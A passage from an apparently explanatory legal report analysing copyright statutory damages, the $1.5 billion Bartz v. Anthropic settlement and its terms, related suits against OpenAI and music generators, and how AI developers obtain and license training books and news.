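| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion | 10.4% |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion | 2.1% |

The settlement comes to about $3,100 per listed work. Class counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) cited an empirical study by Benjamin Brady, Roy Germano and Christopher Sprigman, which found that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. If Anthropic's lawyers had been certain of losing and of a $750 award per work, they would have expected the company to owe $362 million, and settling for $1.5 billion would have been a bad bargain. The price makes more sense as protection against a small chance of a far larger award.

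The percentages in the table assume that a trial has only two outcomes, when a jury could choose any figure in the range. Suppose the company's lawyers see a 50 per cent chance of paying nothing, a 40 per cent chance of $750 per work, a 9 per cent chance of $10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of $150,000. The expected award is then

0.40 × $0.36 billion + 0.09 × $4.8 billion + 0.01 × $72.4 billion ≈ $1.3 billion

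These chances are invented, but the pattern holds for many plausible sets of numbers. The 1 per cent chance of the top award contributes $724 million, more than half the total, although the company would pay $750 per work or less in nine trials out of ten. Raising the estimate of that chance from 1 to 2 per cent would add another $724 million, and nobody can predict a jury's verdict that precisely.

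The calculation also leaves out the costs of continuing the lawsuit. Anthropic handed over 54,782 documents in the less than six weeks between class certification and settlement. The expected loss is lower, however, because a higher court could have ruled for Anthropic on fair use and a trial judge can reduce an excessive jury award.

Anthropic had raised $15 billion by mid-2025, according to its finance chief's declaration, as reported in PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification*. Damages of $72.4 billion would have been nearly five times that. Counting only what the company could pay would lower its expected loss, but the threat of bankruptcy would make it willing to pay more to settle.

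### How class certification changed the stakes

Three writers brought *Bartz*, and six of their books were in the pirated collections. At $150,000 per book, they could have won at most $900,000 in statutory damages, probably less than the cost of the lawyers. Class certification on 17 July 2025 raised the potential maximum about 80,000-fold, based on the final list of works, although neither Anthropic's conduct nor the law of fair use had changed.

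Anthropic argued that each book raised its own questions about ownership, registration and loss. Alsup answered that the plaintiffs could prove most of the case with shared evidence. When Anthropic downloaded files from the pirate libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, it also downloaded catalogues that listed titles, authors, ISBNs and a digital fingerprint for each file. Alsup refused to certify a class for a third collection, Books3, because its 196,640 files came with little more than file names, some as vague as "math". Other developers that downloaded LibGen could expect plaintiffs to use the same method against them. When Anthropic asked to pause the case, it named eight other proposed class actions, against OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and the model developer Mosaic.

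According to Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*, one of Anthropic's lawyers argued that copyright owners didn't need a class because statutory damages exist to make individual suits worth bringing. The argument has some merit, since statutory damages and class actions both address claims that are too small to sue over. But Alsup thought that without a class there would probably be no cases, since few authors could match Anthropic's resources.

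Anthropic also objected that it could face "ruinous" damages, which it calculated as $150,000 times five million books. Alsup replied that the Ninth Circuit had held, in a case against a cinema chain, that judges cannot refuse to certify a class just because the potential liability is enormous.

Certification also concentrates risk. If half a million owners sued separately, some juries would award $750, others $20,000 and others nothing, and the total would end up close to its expected value. In a class trial, one jury judges Anthropic's state of mind, and its finding applies to every book. The expected total might be the same, but high and low verdicts would no longer offset each other.

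### The appeal that was pending when the parties settled

A losing party in a federal case normally has to wait for a final judgment before it appeals. Rule 23(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows an earlier (interlocutory) appeal of a decision to grant or refuse class certification, if the appeals court agrees to hear it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic filed Rule 23(f) petition to appeal Judge Alsup's class certification* (2025) quotes the rule, under which the losing side has 14 days to ask and asking does not pause the case.

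The events moved quickly:

- On 24 July, a week after certification, Anthropic asked Alsup to pause the case.
- On 31 July it asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal.
- On 11 August Alsup refused the pause, and Anthropic then asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency one.
- On 25 August the parties signed a binding outline of the settlement, before the Ninth Circuit had answered either request.

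In its motion to Alsup, Anthropic (2025) said the Ninth Circuit usually takes about three months to decide whether to hear such an appeal, and sometimes more than 120 days. The trial was due to start on 1 December, four months after the petition. Even if the Ninth Circuit had agreed to hear the appeal, it might not have ruled on it before the trial.

The Ninth Circuit is most willing to hear an early appeal of a class certification decision when the decision raises an unsettled and fundamental question, contains an obvious error, or creates a "death knell" situation, in which the defendant is under so much pressure that the merits stop mattering. Anthropic argued that all three applied. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) quoted the company's objection that it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits.

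A losing defendant usually has to post a bond for the amount of the judgment to delay payment during an appeal. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company was "very unlikely" to obtain one for the full statutory damages. The plaintiffs replied that the parties had agreed to cap the bond at $5 billion, according to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025). That weakens the death knell argument considerably, though Anthropic expected at most $5 billion in revenue in 2025.

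In his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), Alsup wrote that the company's forecast "piles assumption upon assumption", since a jury might clear it completely. He also wrote that a big loss would mean that "what it did wrong was also big". Both points are fair, but a company has to decide whether to settle before it knows what the jury will do.

The pending petition gave the authors a reason to settle too. If the Ninth Circuit had overturned certification, their case would have covered only six books. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, counted the petition among the risks that justified the settlement. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has decided whether authors can bring a case like this as a class, and developers in other cases can still argue that they can't.

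### The claims against OpenAI and Microsoft

The news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York do not need a class action, because a handful of companies own millions of articles. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) claims "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages".

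By the publishers' count, the companies copied 10.8 million articles. If every article qualified for statutory damages, the total would be $8.1 billion at the $750 minimum, $324 billion at $30,000 each and $1.62 trillion at $150,000 each. But an article qualifies only if its owner registered it in time. If one in ten qualified, the minimum total would be $810 million.

The rule about compilations could reduce the number of works much further, because newspapers can register whole issues and a court might treat each issue as one work. In 2010 the Second Circuit allowed one award per album for songs that the owners had issued as albums. Later it upheld separate awards for songs that the record companies had also sold individually. Publishers can argue that their articles resemble the songs in the later case because they put each article online separately. If Stein counted issues, and an average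 issue held 200 articles, the 10.8 million works would shrink to 54,000. The minimum would then be about $40 million and the maximum $8.1 billion.

The total depends even more on which conduct the judge finds unlawful. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) contrasted the publishers' count with OpenAI's count of 24 verbatim reproductions of articles in 20 million chat logs. If training itself infringes, the publishers' larger number is the starting point. If only those 24 reproductions infringe, and each copied a different registered article, the maximum is $3.6 million. The logs cover only some of ChatGPT's conversations, so the true number is probably higher, but a ruling that training is fair use would still remove nearly all the exposure.

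OpenAI asked Stein for that ruling in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Book authors, who describe themselves as class plaintiffs, are also suing OpenAI and filed their own *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), so their claims add to the publishers' total.

### Other claims counted per violation

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 added two more kinds of claim to the copyright statute. Section 1201 prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to a work, and a plaintiff can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act. In September 2025, the major record companies added such a claim to their suit against the AI music generator Suno, alleging that it had bypassed YouTube's protections to copy recordings.

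Section 1202 prohibits removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, if the remover knows or should know that this will help infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. A developer that stripped the bylines from 100,000 articles would face at least $250 million in damages, more than three times the minimum for ordinary infringement of the same number of works.

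Section 1202 also appeals to plaintiffs because they can use it without having registered their works, and many online-only publishers never register their articles. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that The Intercept had made a section 1202 claim the core of its case against OpenAI. But the claim is harder to prove than copying because of the requirement about what the remover knew. In April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) let the Daily News plaintiffs and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue section 1202 claims against OpenAI over the removal of copyright management information, but dismissed The Times's claim and all such claims against Microsoft.

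### Constitutional limits

The Constitution's due process clause limits the penalties a legislature can authorise, but the limit is loose. In *St. Louis, I.M. and S. Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had overcharged two sisters by 66 cents each, and an Arkansas law entitled each of them to a penalty of $50 to $300. The Supreme Court upheld awards of $75 each, holding that a penalty is unconstitutional only if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned" to the offence and obviously unreasonable. The Court declined to judge the awards by their ratio to the overcharge, which was more than a hundred to one, because the penalty also served the public's interest in railways charging legal fares.

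In the best-known copyright case on due process limits to damages, record companies sued Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, over 24 of the songs she had shared on the file-sharing network Kazaa. Three juries awarded $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million for the same songs. The trial judge held that due process allowed no more than $54,000. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* (2012), the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit applied the *Williams* test and restored the $222,000 award, or $9,250 per song. At that rate, the award for the *Bartz* list would have been about $4.5 billion.

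The verdicts for the same 24 songs varied almost ninefold, which supports the developers' complaint that nobody can predict an award. But the Eighth Circuit also said that proportionality depends on the total as well as the amount per work, and it did not rule on multi-million-dollar awards. The Ninth Circuit went further in a 2022 case about ViSalus's automated marketing calls. Congress had set a minimum of $500 per call, and 1.85 million calls produced an award of $925 million. The Ninth Circuit held that, in extreme cases, a total can be unconstitutional even if each amount in it is lawful, and sent the award back to the trial court for review.

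Anthropic could have relied on the ViSalus decision, but a defendant can raise that argument only after a jury has set an award, because until then there is no total. The defendant has to risk a trial, and perhaps find the money for a bond, before it learns whether the Constitution limits the award. In settlement talks, the limit lowers A somewhat because the highest totals are less likely to survive an appeal, but a defendant still needs to pay to avoid the risk.

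### The arguments for reform and for deterrence

Pamela Samuelson and Tara Wheatland made the standard case for reform in a 2009 law review article, *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law*. They argued that awards are often arbitrary and inconsistent, and sometimes grossly excessive, because the statute gives almost no guidance on where in the range an award should fall and courts have not developed principles to fill the gap. They thought this departed from both Congress's intent and the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages, which depend on how bad the conduct was and how the award compares with the harm. They proposed principles, drawn from cases they considered well decided, that judges could adopt without new legislation, but added that Congress might need to act as well. Sprigman (2022), a law professor, also stressed how wide the range is and discussed possible reforms.

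The congressional report on the 1976 Act supports part of their reading, describing the higher maximum for wilful infringement as a provision for "exceptional cases". But a company that copies on a plausible but mistaken theory of fair use may face the same maximum as one that sells pirated books. In 2000, for instance, a judge awarded $25,000 per CD against the music start-up MP3.com, which had argued fair use.

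The same congressional report also gives the main defence of the system, which is that a realistic floor on damages preserves the law's "intended deterrent effect". If an infringer caught with a pirated book owed only its price, piracy would never cost more than buying, and it would cost nothing whenever the owner failed to notice. To remove the incentive to pirate, the award has to equal the price divided by the chance of being caught. For a $10 book and a one in ten chance of detection, that is $100.

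Copyright owners are unlikely to detect copying inside a company. According to class counsel, Anthropic did not disclose its downloads from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror until just before the main motions, after the authors had sued. Even so, the formula does not justify the whole range of awards. For a $10 book, it supports $750 if owners catch one infringer in 75, but it supports $150,000 only if they catch one in 15,000.

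Some authors thought the *Bartz* settlement was too small to deter anyone, given what AI companies are worth. At the hearing on the deal, by contrast, Alsup said the damages might have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10" per book, because Anthropic could lawfully have bought second-hand copies for a dollar each and scanned them. The statutory minimum rules out an award that low, so his remark is best read as an estimate of the authors' actual loss.

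The strength of each side's case depends on the conduct. Downloading from a pirate library has a cheap and lawful alternative, so a penalty that deters such downloads does little harm. Training on lawfully bought books may well be fair use, as Alsup held, but the threat of $150,000 per work can still push a developer into paying for a licence it does not need or leaving the books out of its training data.

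## What a settlement requires and what it leaves open

A settlement changes only what the parties agree to change. Under the settlement that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved on 20 July 2026, Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated books. It may keep training Claude on other copies of the same books, but at its own legal risk, because the authors gave it no licence. Some music companies' settlements with AI developers go further and control how a product works.

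### The money

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), which both sides signed on 5 September 2025, divides the $1.5 billion into four instalments. Anthropic owed $300 million within days of preliminary approval and another $300 million within days of final approval. Two payments of $450 million, plus interest, were due within one and two years of preliminary approval, the last in September 2027. But a stock market flotation that raises at least $10 billion brings the last payment forward to 30 days after the flotation closes. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported in November that the company's flotation had triggered this clause, making the payment due about nine months early. The whole settlement is less than 2 per cent of the flotation's $81.3 billion.

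The fund pays the same amount for each claimed work, and unclaimed money goes to the owners who did claim. By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works, or 91.3 per cent. The Association of American Publishers later reported 92.77 per cent. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, some estimates put average participation in class actions below 10 per cent. Claiming was unusually easy in this case. The settlement administrator delivered notices to potential owners of 99.5 per cent of the works, and Anthropic accepted for the purposes of the settlement that every listed book met the conditions on registration and downloading, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights.

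In a calculation published by Writer Beware, the novelist Courtney Milan put the payment at $3,127 per claimed work, slightly more than the settlement's average of $3,109 per listed work. Legal fees and administration take about 8 per cent of the fund, but unclaimed shares come to about 9 per cent, so the two roughly cancel out.

Authors often receive only half of this, because the default is an equal split when a publisher still holds the rights to a trade book. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring it about $21 million. Many authors resent the split, but it gives publishers a reason to support similar claims against other developers.

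The first payments were late. TAA's *Next steps in Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), a guide for textbook and academic authors, reported that they would begin by 15 November and that the first round would pay $2,203.56 per work. Hershberger's *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (2026) described trouble with the claims process in September. In October the parties told the court that they expected to pay in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reported on 28 November that the money had started to reach authors. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, this round pays about 70 per cent of each award, and the rest will follow Anthropic's final deposit. Owners who disagree about how to split a payment have to wait for a later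 round.

### What Anthropic bought

In return for the money, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including for training. They kept all claims about what Claude writes, past or future, and all claims about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 on. Under the agreement, the release is not a licence to download, scan or train on anything.

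The settlement left Anthropic with much the same legal risk for future training as a developer that has never settled. For example, a novelist may have received her share of the settlement for a book that Anthropic downloaded in 2021 and later bought and scanned. If Anthropic uses the scan to train a new model in 2027, she can sue over that. Anthropic would cite Judge Alsup's fair use ruling, but the ruling would not bind the judge in her case.

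Owners of books outside the list also kept all their claims, even over the past downloads. Millions of the downloaded files are of such books, but for most of the owners a suit would not be worth the cost, because late registration rules out statutory damages. The settlement gives authors and publishers a clear reason to register books on time. Writer Beware quotes an author who received no settlement payment for three books because the publisher had never registered them.

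The agreement gave Anthropic 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files it had taken from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them, and to certify to the authors' lawyers that it had done so. It may keep its scans, and it must keep any pirated files that the law or another court requires it to preserve. That exception could matter because other plaintiffs are suing over the same downloads and the files are evidence.

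Destroying the files was probably a small loss for Anthropic. The company stated in the agreement that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, and no model had to change.

Neither Anthropic nor the class members conceded the other's position on whether Anthropic had acted lawfully, and both agreed that, as far as the law allows, nobody may use the settlement elsewhere as evidence of liability. The release protects only Anthropic, its subsidiaries and their staff. Another developer that downloaded the same files owes nothing under the agreement and can still be sued.

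### Objections, fees and appeals

The court received 350 valid requests to opt out on time, covering 1,802 works, or less than 0.4 per cent of the list. Another 54 people or companies filed objections or comments, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection.

Many objectors argued that $3,000 was too little when the statute allows $150,000. She answered that they had not realistically weighed the risks of trial. The class would have received nothing if it had lost, and even a multi-billion-dollar verdict might have been delayed for years or reduced on constitutional grounds. Others complained that the list left out their books. She held that owners of unlisted books were not in the class and had lost no claims, so they had no standing to object.

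She gave the same answer to a complaint about group registrations, where it seems less satisfying. According to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026), one objector pointed out that books registered together count as a single work, so an author with 40 books under one registration would receive one payment. That comes to less than $80 a book.

Some objectors wanted a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, a ban on training on scanned books, or the deletion of Anthropic's models. The judge replied that these demands went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. A judge reviewing a class settlement can reject it as unfair but cannot rewrite its terms.

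The authors' lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million, and received $101.6 million, or 6.8 per cent of the fund. The judge valued their time at $27.1 million and multiplied it by 3.75, partly to reward them for the risk of earning nothing. A firm that earns 3.75 times the value of its time when it wins and nothing when it loses breaks even if its chance of winning is 1 ÷ 3.75, or about 27 per cent. The 6.92 multiplier the lawyers requested would have lowered that to about 14 per cent. This is a crude estimate, because hourly rates of up to $2,250 already include a profit and a case that fails early uses fewer hours. The fee award still matters to other developers because it affects which long-shot claims law firms are willing to finance.

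Three appeals followed in August. Two were by lawyers who had helped with the settlement but received no share of the fees (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*). The third, filed on 31 August, 12 days after the usual deadline, was by a class member who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. Appeals about fees alone do not delay payments, but the agreement bars payments to authors while any other appeal is pending. The payments in November therefore suggest that the class member's appeal was no longer blocking them.

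### Settlements that control a product

The first agreement to limit what a chatbot may output came from an earlier suit against Anthropic. In October 2023, Concord, ABKCO and Universal's publishing arm sued because Claude reproduced song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics and Claude from repeating them. The parties resolved the output request in a stipulation, which Judge Eumi Lee made a court order in January 2025.

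Anthropic must keep the filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics and apply similar ones to every new model and product. It may redesign the filters as long as they do not become materially less effective. If a publisher reports a failure, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining how and when it will fix the problem or stating that it will not. The publisher can then go back to the judge.

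Anthropic already had these filters, so the stipulation mainly kept it from dropping them. But it also covers future models, which the *Bartz* settlement does not, and the publishers can enforce it without a new lawsuit. The stipulation did not affect the training data, and Judge Lee refused in March 2025 to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued.

The music generators Suno and Udio, which turn written descriptions into songs, had to make much larger changes. Universal, Warner and Sony sued both companies in June 2024 for training on their recordings. In October 2025 Universal settled with Udio for an undisclosed sum and agreed to license its music. Udio promised a new service, planned for 2026, trained on licensed music. It also agreed to become a "walled garden", where users can make and play songs but cannot take them elsewhere. Udio switched off downloads as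 soon as it announced the deal, and after complaints gave users 48 hours to retrieve the songs they had made. Warner settled with Udio the next month.

Warner's settlement with Suno, also in November 2025, restricted the product less. Suno promised to launch models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its old ones. Free users would no longer be able to download songs, and paying users would have a monthly download limit. Suno could therefore keep selling songs for use outside its service, which Udio had given up.

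The download restrictions directly address market dilution, the harm Judge Chhabria described in *Kadrey*, because a generated song that cannot leave Udio cannot compete with human musicians on Spotify. No court had ordered such a restriction, and one probably would not have, because a judge who finds infringement normally prohibits the infringing conduct rather than redesigning the business.

These promises are harder for outsiders to check than the *Bartz* terms. The music suits were not class actions, so no judge had to approve the settlements, and the public knows about them mainly from company announcements. Each settlement binds only the companies that signed it. Universal and Sony continued their suits after Warner settled with Suno.

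### How a payment becomes a reference price

A judge has to approve a class settlement in public, so lawyers in the field could see what Anthropic paid. If the list of works had grown past 500,000, the agreement would have required Anthropic to pay $3,000 for each extra one.

Suppose that authors with 100,000 registered books sue another developer for downloading them from LibGen. At the *Bartz* rate of about $3,100 a book, their claim comes to $310 million, an obvious opening demand. The developer will argue for a discount, and might offer half as much if no judge has certified a class and its lawyers see a 50 per cent chance that one will. A developer that had instead bought and scanned the books could rely on Alsup's reasoning and argue that the *Bartz* rate is irrelevant, since Anthropic paid to settle claims over pirated copies.

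According to AI Law Wiki, one objector warned that the settlement let AI companies pay less for mass piracy than for licences. This has some support. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year training licence with a technology company at $5,000 per title, with half going to the author. A developer that expects owners to catch only one download in three would also expect piracy to cost about $1,000 a book rather than $3,100.

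But the HarperCollins licence permits three years of training, whereas Anthropic paid for past conduct and got no future rights. Developers can also buy second-hand copies and scan them, a cheaper option that Alsup approved. The *Bartz* rate makes piracy look much more expensive than buying and scanning, so on its own it should push developers towards second-hand books more than towards licences.

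### The authors who opted out

Anthropic could cancel the settlement if owners opted out more than a certain number of works. The public copy of the agreement leaves the number blank, presumably so that nobody could organise opt-outs to reach it. The authors' lawyers also promised not to encourage owners to opt out.

Leaving the settlement looks financially unattractive unless a rightsholder expects a large jury award. The 1,802 works that were withdrawn would have received about $5.6 million in the settlement. In court, they would bring $1.4 million at the minimum of $750 each, or $270 million at the maximum for wilful infringement. Because the listed books all have timely registrations, a plaintiff who wins can also ask the judge to make Anthropic pay the legal fees.

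About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed a group of joined lawsuits, according to Writer Beware. One is Laura Esquivel, the Mexican author of *Like Water for Chocolate*. She missed the deadline, but the judge let her opt out because she had learned of the settlement a day too late, could not read the English notice and then had a stroke. The judge also accepted a late request from her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, but rejected the other late requests.

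In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity together. They objected in their complaint that the settlement paid class members only 2 per cent of the statutory maximum. The publisher of "Chicken Soup for the Soul" also sued several developers at once.

The settlement also did not stop other copyright holders from suing over conduct that the lawsuit had made public. In January 2026, Concord and Universal's publishing arm filed a second suit against Anthropic, alleging that it had used BitTorrent to download songbooks containing their lyrics and sheet music. They had learned about the downloading from *Bartz*. They alleged infringement of more than 20,000 songs and sought over $3 billion in damages, twice what Anthropic was paying the authors.

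### The case against settlement

Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, made the classic argument against settling in his 1984 article *Against Settlement*, when judges and reformers were promoting settlement as a cure for crowded courts. He called settlement "the civil analogue of plea bargaining" and thought courts should tolerate it without encouraging it.

He argued that a poor plaintiff may accept a bad offer because she needs money now or cannot afford a trial, and that people who negotiate for a group may lack real authority to consent for its members. He also argued that a judge who has never decided who was right has little basis for supervising the parties afterwards. His broader objection is that courts exist to interpret the law and apply it publicly, as well as to end disputes. When a case settles, he wrote, society pays "a price it does not know it is paying", because it loses a ruling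 that would have guided everyone.

Fiss's worry about poor plaintiffs applies poorly to *Bartz*. The authors who sued had experienced lawyers who were paid only if they won, and Anthropic, not the authors, complained of pressure to settle. His worry about consent applies better. No one filed a claim for roughly 7 per cent of the listed works. Apart from the few who opted out, the owners of those works gave up their legal claims against Anthropic without being paid.

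The settlement also deprived the public of several rulings. The trial would have tested whether keeping a pirated library was wilful infringement, and an appeal might have produced Ninth Circuit decisions. Other developers that downloaded from LibGen can now refer to the settlement amount, but they have no legal rule to follow.

Defenders of settlement answer that claimants need money as well as precedents. The authors sued in August 2024, and payments began 27 months later. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020 and waited more than six years for the Third Circuit's decision, which came long after Ross had closed. Settlement also avoids an all-or-nothing result. If the class had an 80 per cent chance of winning, a jury would have had to award an average of about $3,900 per work for the expected value of a trial to match the settlement. That is more than five times the most common award.

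Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a law professor, took the reply further in her 1995 article *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, arguing that a court usually has to declare one side the winner, whereas the parties can design a solution that suits both. The music deals are an example. A verdict against Udio would have led to damages and perhaps an injunction, but probably not a licensed service in which musicians have a financial interest.

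When a case settles, the public loses a possible appeals court ruling, and how much that matters depends on who settles. One settlement among more than a hundred suits will not stop the appeals courts from deciding whether training is fair use, and OpenAI is still fighting its case in New York. But the companies with the most damaging evidence against them have the strongest reason to settle. If developers that used pirate libraries keep paying to end their cases, the appeals courts may decide whether training is fair use long before they decide whether a developer may train on pirated copies.

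## What developers train on and how they obtain it

Developers can get books for training by licensing them from publishers, buying print copies and scanning them, or downloading them from pirate libraries. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each changed their method at least once since 2021. These changes began before June 2025, when judges first ruled on training a chatbot with books, so those rulings cannot have caused them, but lawsuits against other companies or the expectation of being sued may have.

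### Anthropic's switch to print books

In his fair use order in *Bartz*, Judge Alsup described how Anthropic obtained books. In 2021 the company downloaded Books3 and then at least five million files from LibGen. In July 2022 it added at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

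For legal reasons, Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences that spring, then let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books in bulk, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

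Anthropic hired Turvey six months before the *Bartz* authors sued and 16 months before Alsup ruled. But authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta, music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Those complaints are a plausible reason for the hire. The purchases also suggest a legal motive, because Anthropic already had pirated copies of some of the books it bought. Buying those books gave it little new text but a much better defence. Anthropic probably also scanned some books that the pirate libraries lacked, so the wish for more data explains part of the spending too.

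Anthropic's book scanning resembles a practice that the Second Circuit approved in 2015, when it held that Google could scan library books to build a search engine. That ruling does not bind judges in California, where Anthropic is based, but it was the best available authority for copying whole books without permission. Anthropic hired a manager from Google's project, which suggests that it used the project as a model, though Judge Alsup made no finding on whether it did.

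### Meta's abandoned licences

Meta moved in the opposite direction, from seeking licences to using LibGen. According to Judge Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey* and documents unsealed in the case, it considered spending up to $100 million on licences for books. Few publishers responded, and some that did could not license their fiction for AI training because the authors held that right. Staff complained in internal messages that one offer was too expensive and that sellers were slow to deliver. Meta paused the talks in April 2023. After the question went to Mark Zuckerberg, the company approved the use of LibGen, which its engineers had started downloading in late 2022.

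A Meta director of engineering also gave a legal reason for avoiding licences, writing that if the company licensed one book, "we won't be able to lean into fair use strategy".

Meta paused the talks almost three months before authors first sued an AI developer over books. Cost and delay may be enough to explain the decision, but the director's message shows that at least one manager was already considering how a purchase would look in court. Meta did not change its approach after it was sued, at least at first. In 2024, while *Kadrey* was pending, it used BitTorrent to download more pirated books through Anna's Archive.

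Meta went back to buying licences, this time for news. In October 2024 it signed a deal with Reuters, and in December 2025 it announced agreements with CNN, Fox News, USA Today, Le Monde and other publishers, so that its chatbot could answer questions about current news. The December deals came six months after Meta won *Kadrey*, which suggests that fear of losing in court may not have been its only reason for buying licences. However, Chhabria's ruling covered just thirteen authors, and he had warned that news publishers might have a stronger case.

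### OpenAI's two book collections

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model it later developed into ChatGPT, listed two book collections, Books1 and Books2, in the model's training data. Together they held 67 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and supplied 16 per cent of the training mix. OpenAI staff had downloaded them from LibGen in 2018. The company told the authors suing it that it had stopped training on the collections in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it no longer used them. The authors dispute that explanation.

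Authors first sued OpenAI in June 2023, so OpenAI was not reacting to their suit, though it may have expected one. Outsiders cannot tell what replaced the two collections, because OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gave no details of the training data.

### What developers have paid for licences

In July 2023 OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's text archive. It announced the deal 15 days after the first lawsuit by authors, too soon for the suit to have prompted it. Over the next 18 months OpenAI signed deals with Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and others. Buyers and sellers rarely publish prices, so some of the best-known figures come from press reports.

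| Seller and buyer | Date | Sum | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, to Google and others | Early 2024 | $203 million in total, over two to three years | Reddit's flotation prospectus |
| Informa, owner of Taylor & Francis, to Microsoft | May 2024 | $10 million at first, then annual payments | Informa |
| Wiley, to an unnamed technology company | 2024 | $23 million | Wiley |
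| News Corp, to OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns |
| Dotdash Meredith, to OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Press estimate from the publisher's accounts |
| The New York Times, to Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | The Wall Street Journal |

All but one of these deals came before any US judge had ruled on fair use and AI training. The exception is the Times's deal with Amazon, signed three months after Judge Bibas ruled against Ross and a few weeks before the California rulings. The Times's December 2023 suit against OpenAI is more likely than these rulings to have influenced the 2024 deals, because it showed other developers that a large publisher might sue if talks failed. The Times had tried for months to negotiate payment from OpenAI before it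 sued.

Developers may also sign licensing agreements because their new products need current articles. Training data doesn't cover events after it was collected, so a chatbot needs access to today's articles to answer questions about today's news. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024, and several of its contracts let it show publishers' content with links. Amazon's deal with The Times covers excerpts in products such as Alexa as well as training. A developer would want such agreements even if every court held that training was fair use, because a chatbot that repeats or closely summarises an article competes with it more directly than training on it does.

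Developers were also losing free access to websites. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, which let site owners exclude it in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that within a year owners had closed off about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and more than 28 per cent of its most actively maintained sources. A licence restores access. But many owners blocked crawlers over the same grievance that led others to sue, so blocking is only partly separate from the lawsuits as a cause of licensing.

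Blocking also creates new legal claims. Mills reported that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, alleging that it had scraped their sites in breach of the terms of service and bypassed technical protections. The Ninth Circuit has held that breaking an access lock can be unlawful even when no copyright infringement follows, so a fair use ruling might not end such a claim. But publishers will probably need more than a robots.txt file. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, because the file only contains a request that crawlers stay out and does not block them.

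Developers want books and journalism because they want better data, but that doesn't explain why they pay for books, since pirate libraries offered the same ones for free. Legal risk is therefore the best explanation for Anthropic's book purchases. News licences have several good explanations, and lawsuits may have raised their price more than they created the demand.

### How buying licences can expand copyright

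James Gibson, a law professor, explained in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007) how licences can change the law without a new statute or a lost case. He was writing about film-makers and other users who paid for permission they might not have needed. The process has four steps:

1. The limits of fair use are vague, and the penalty for misjudging them is high.
2. Cautious companies buy licences for uses that a court might have allowed for free.
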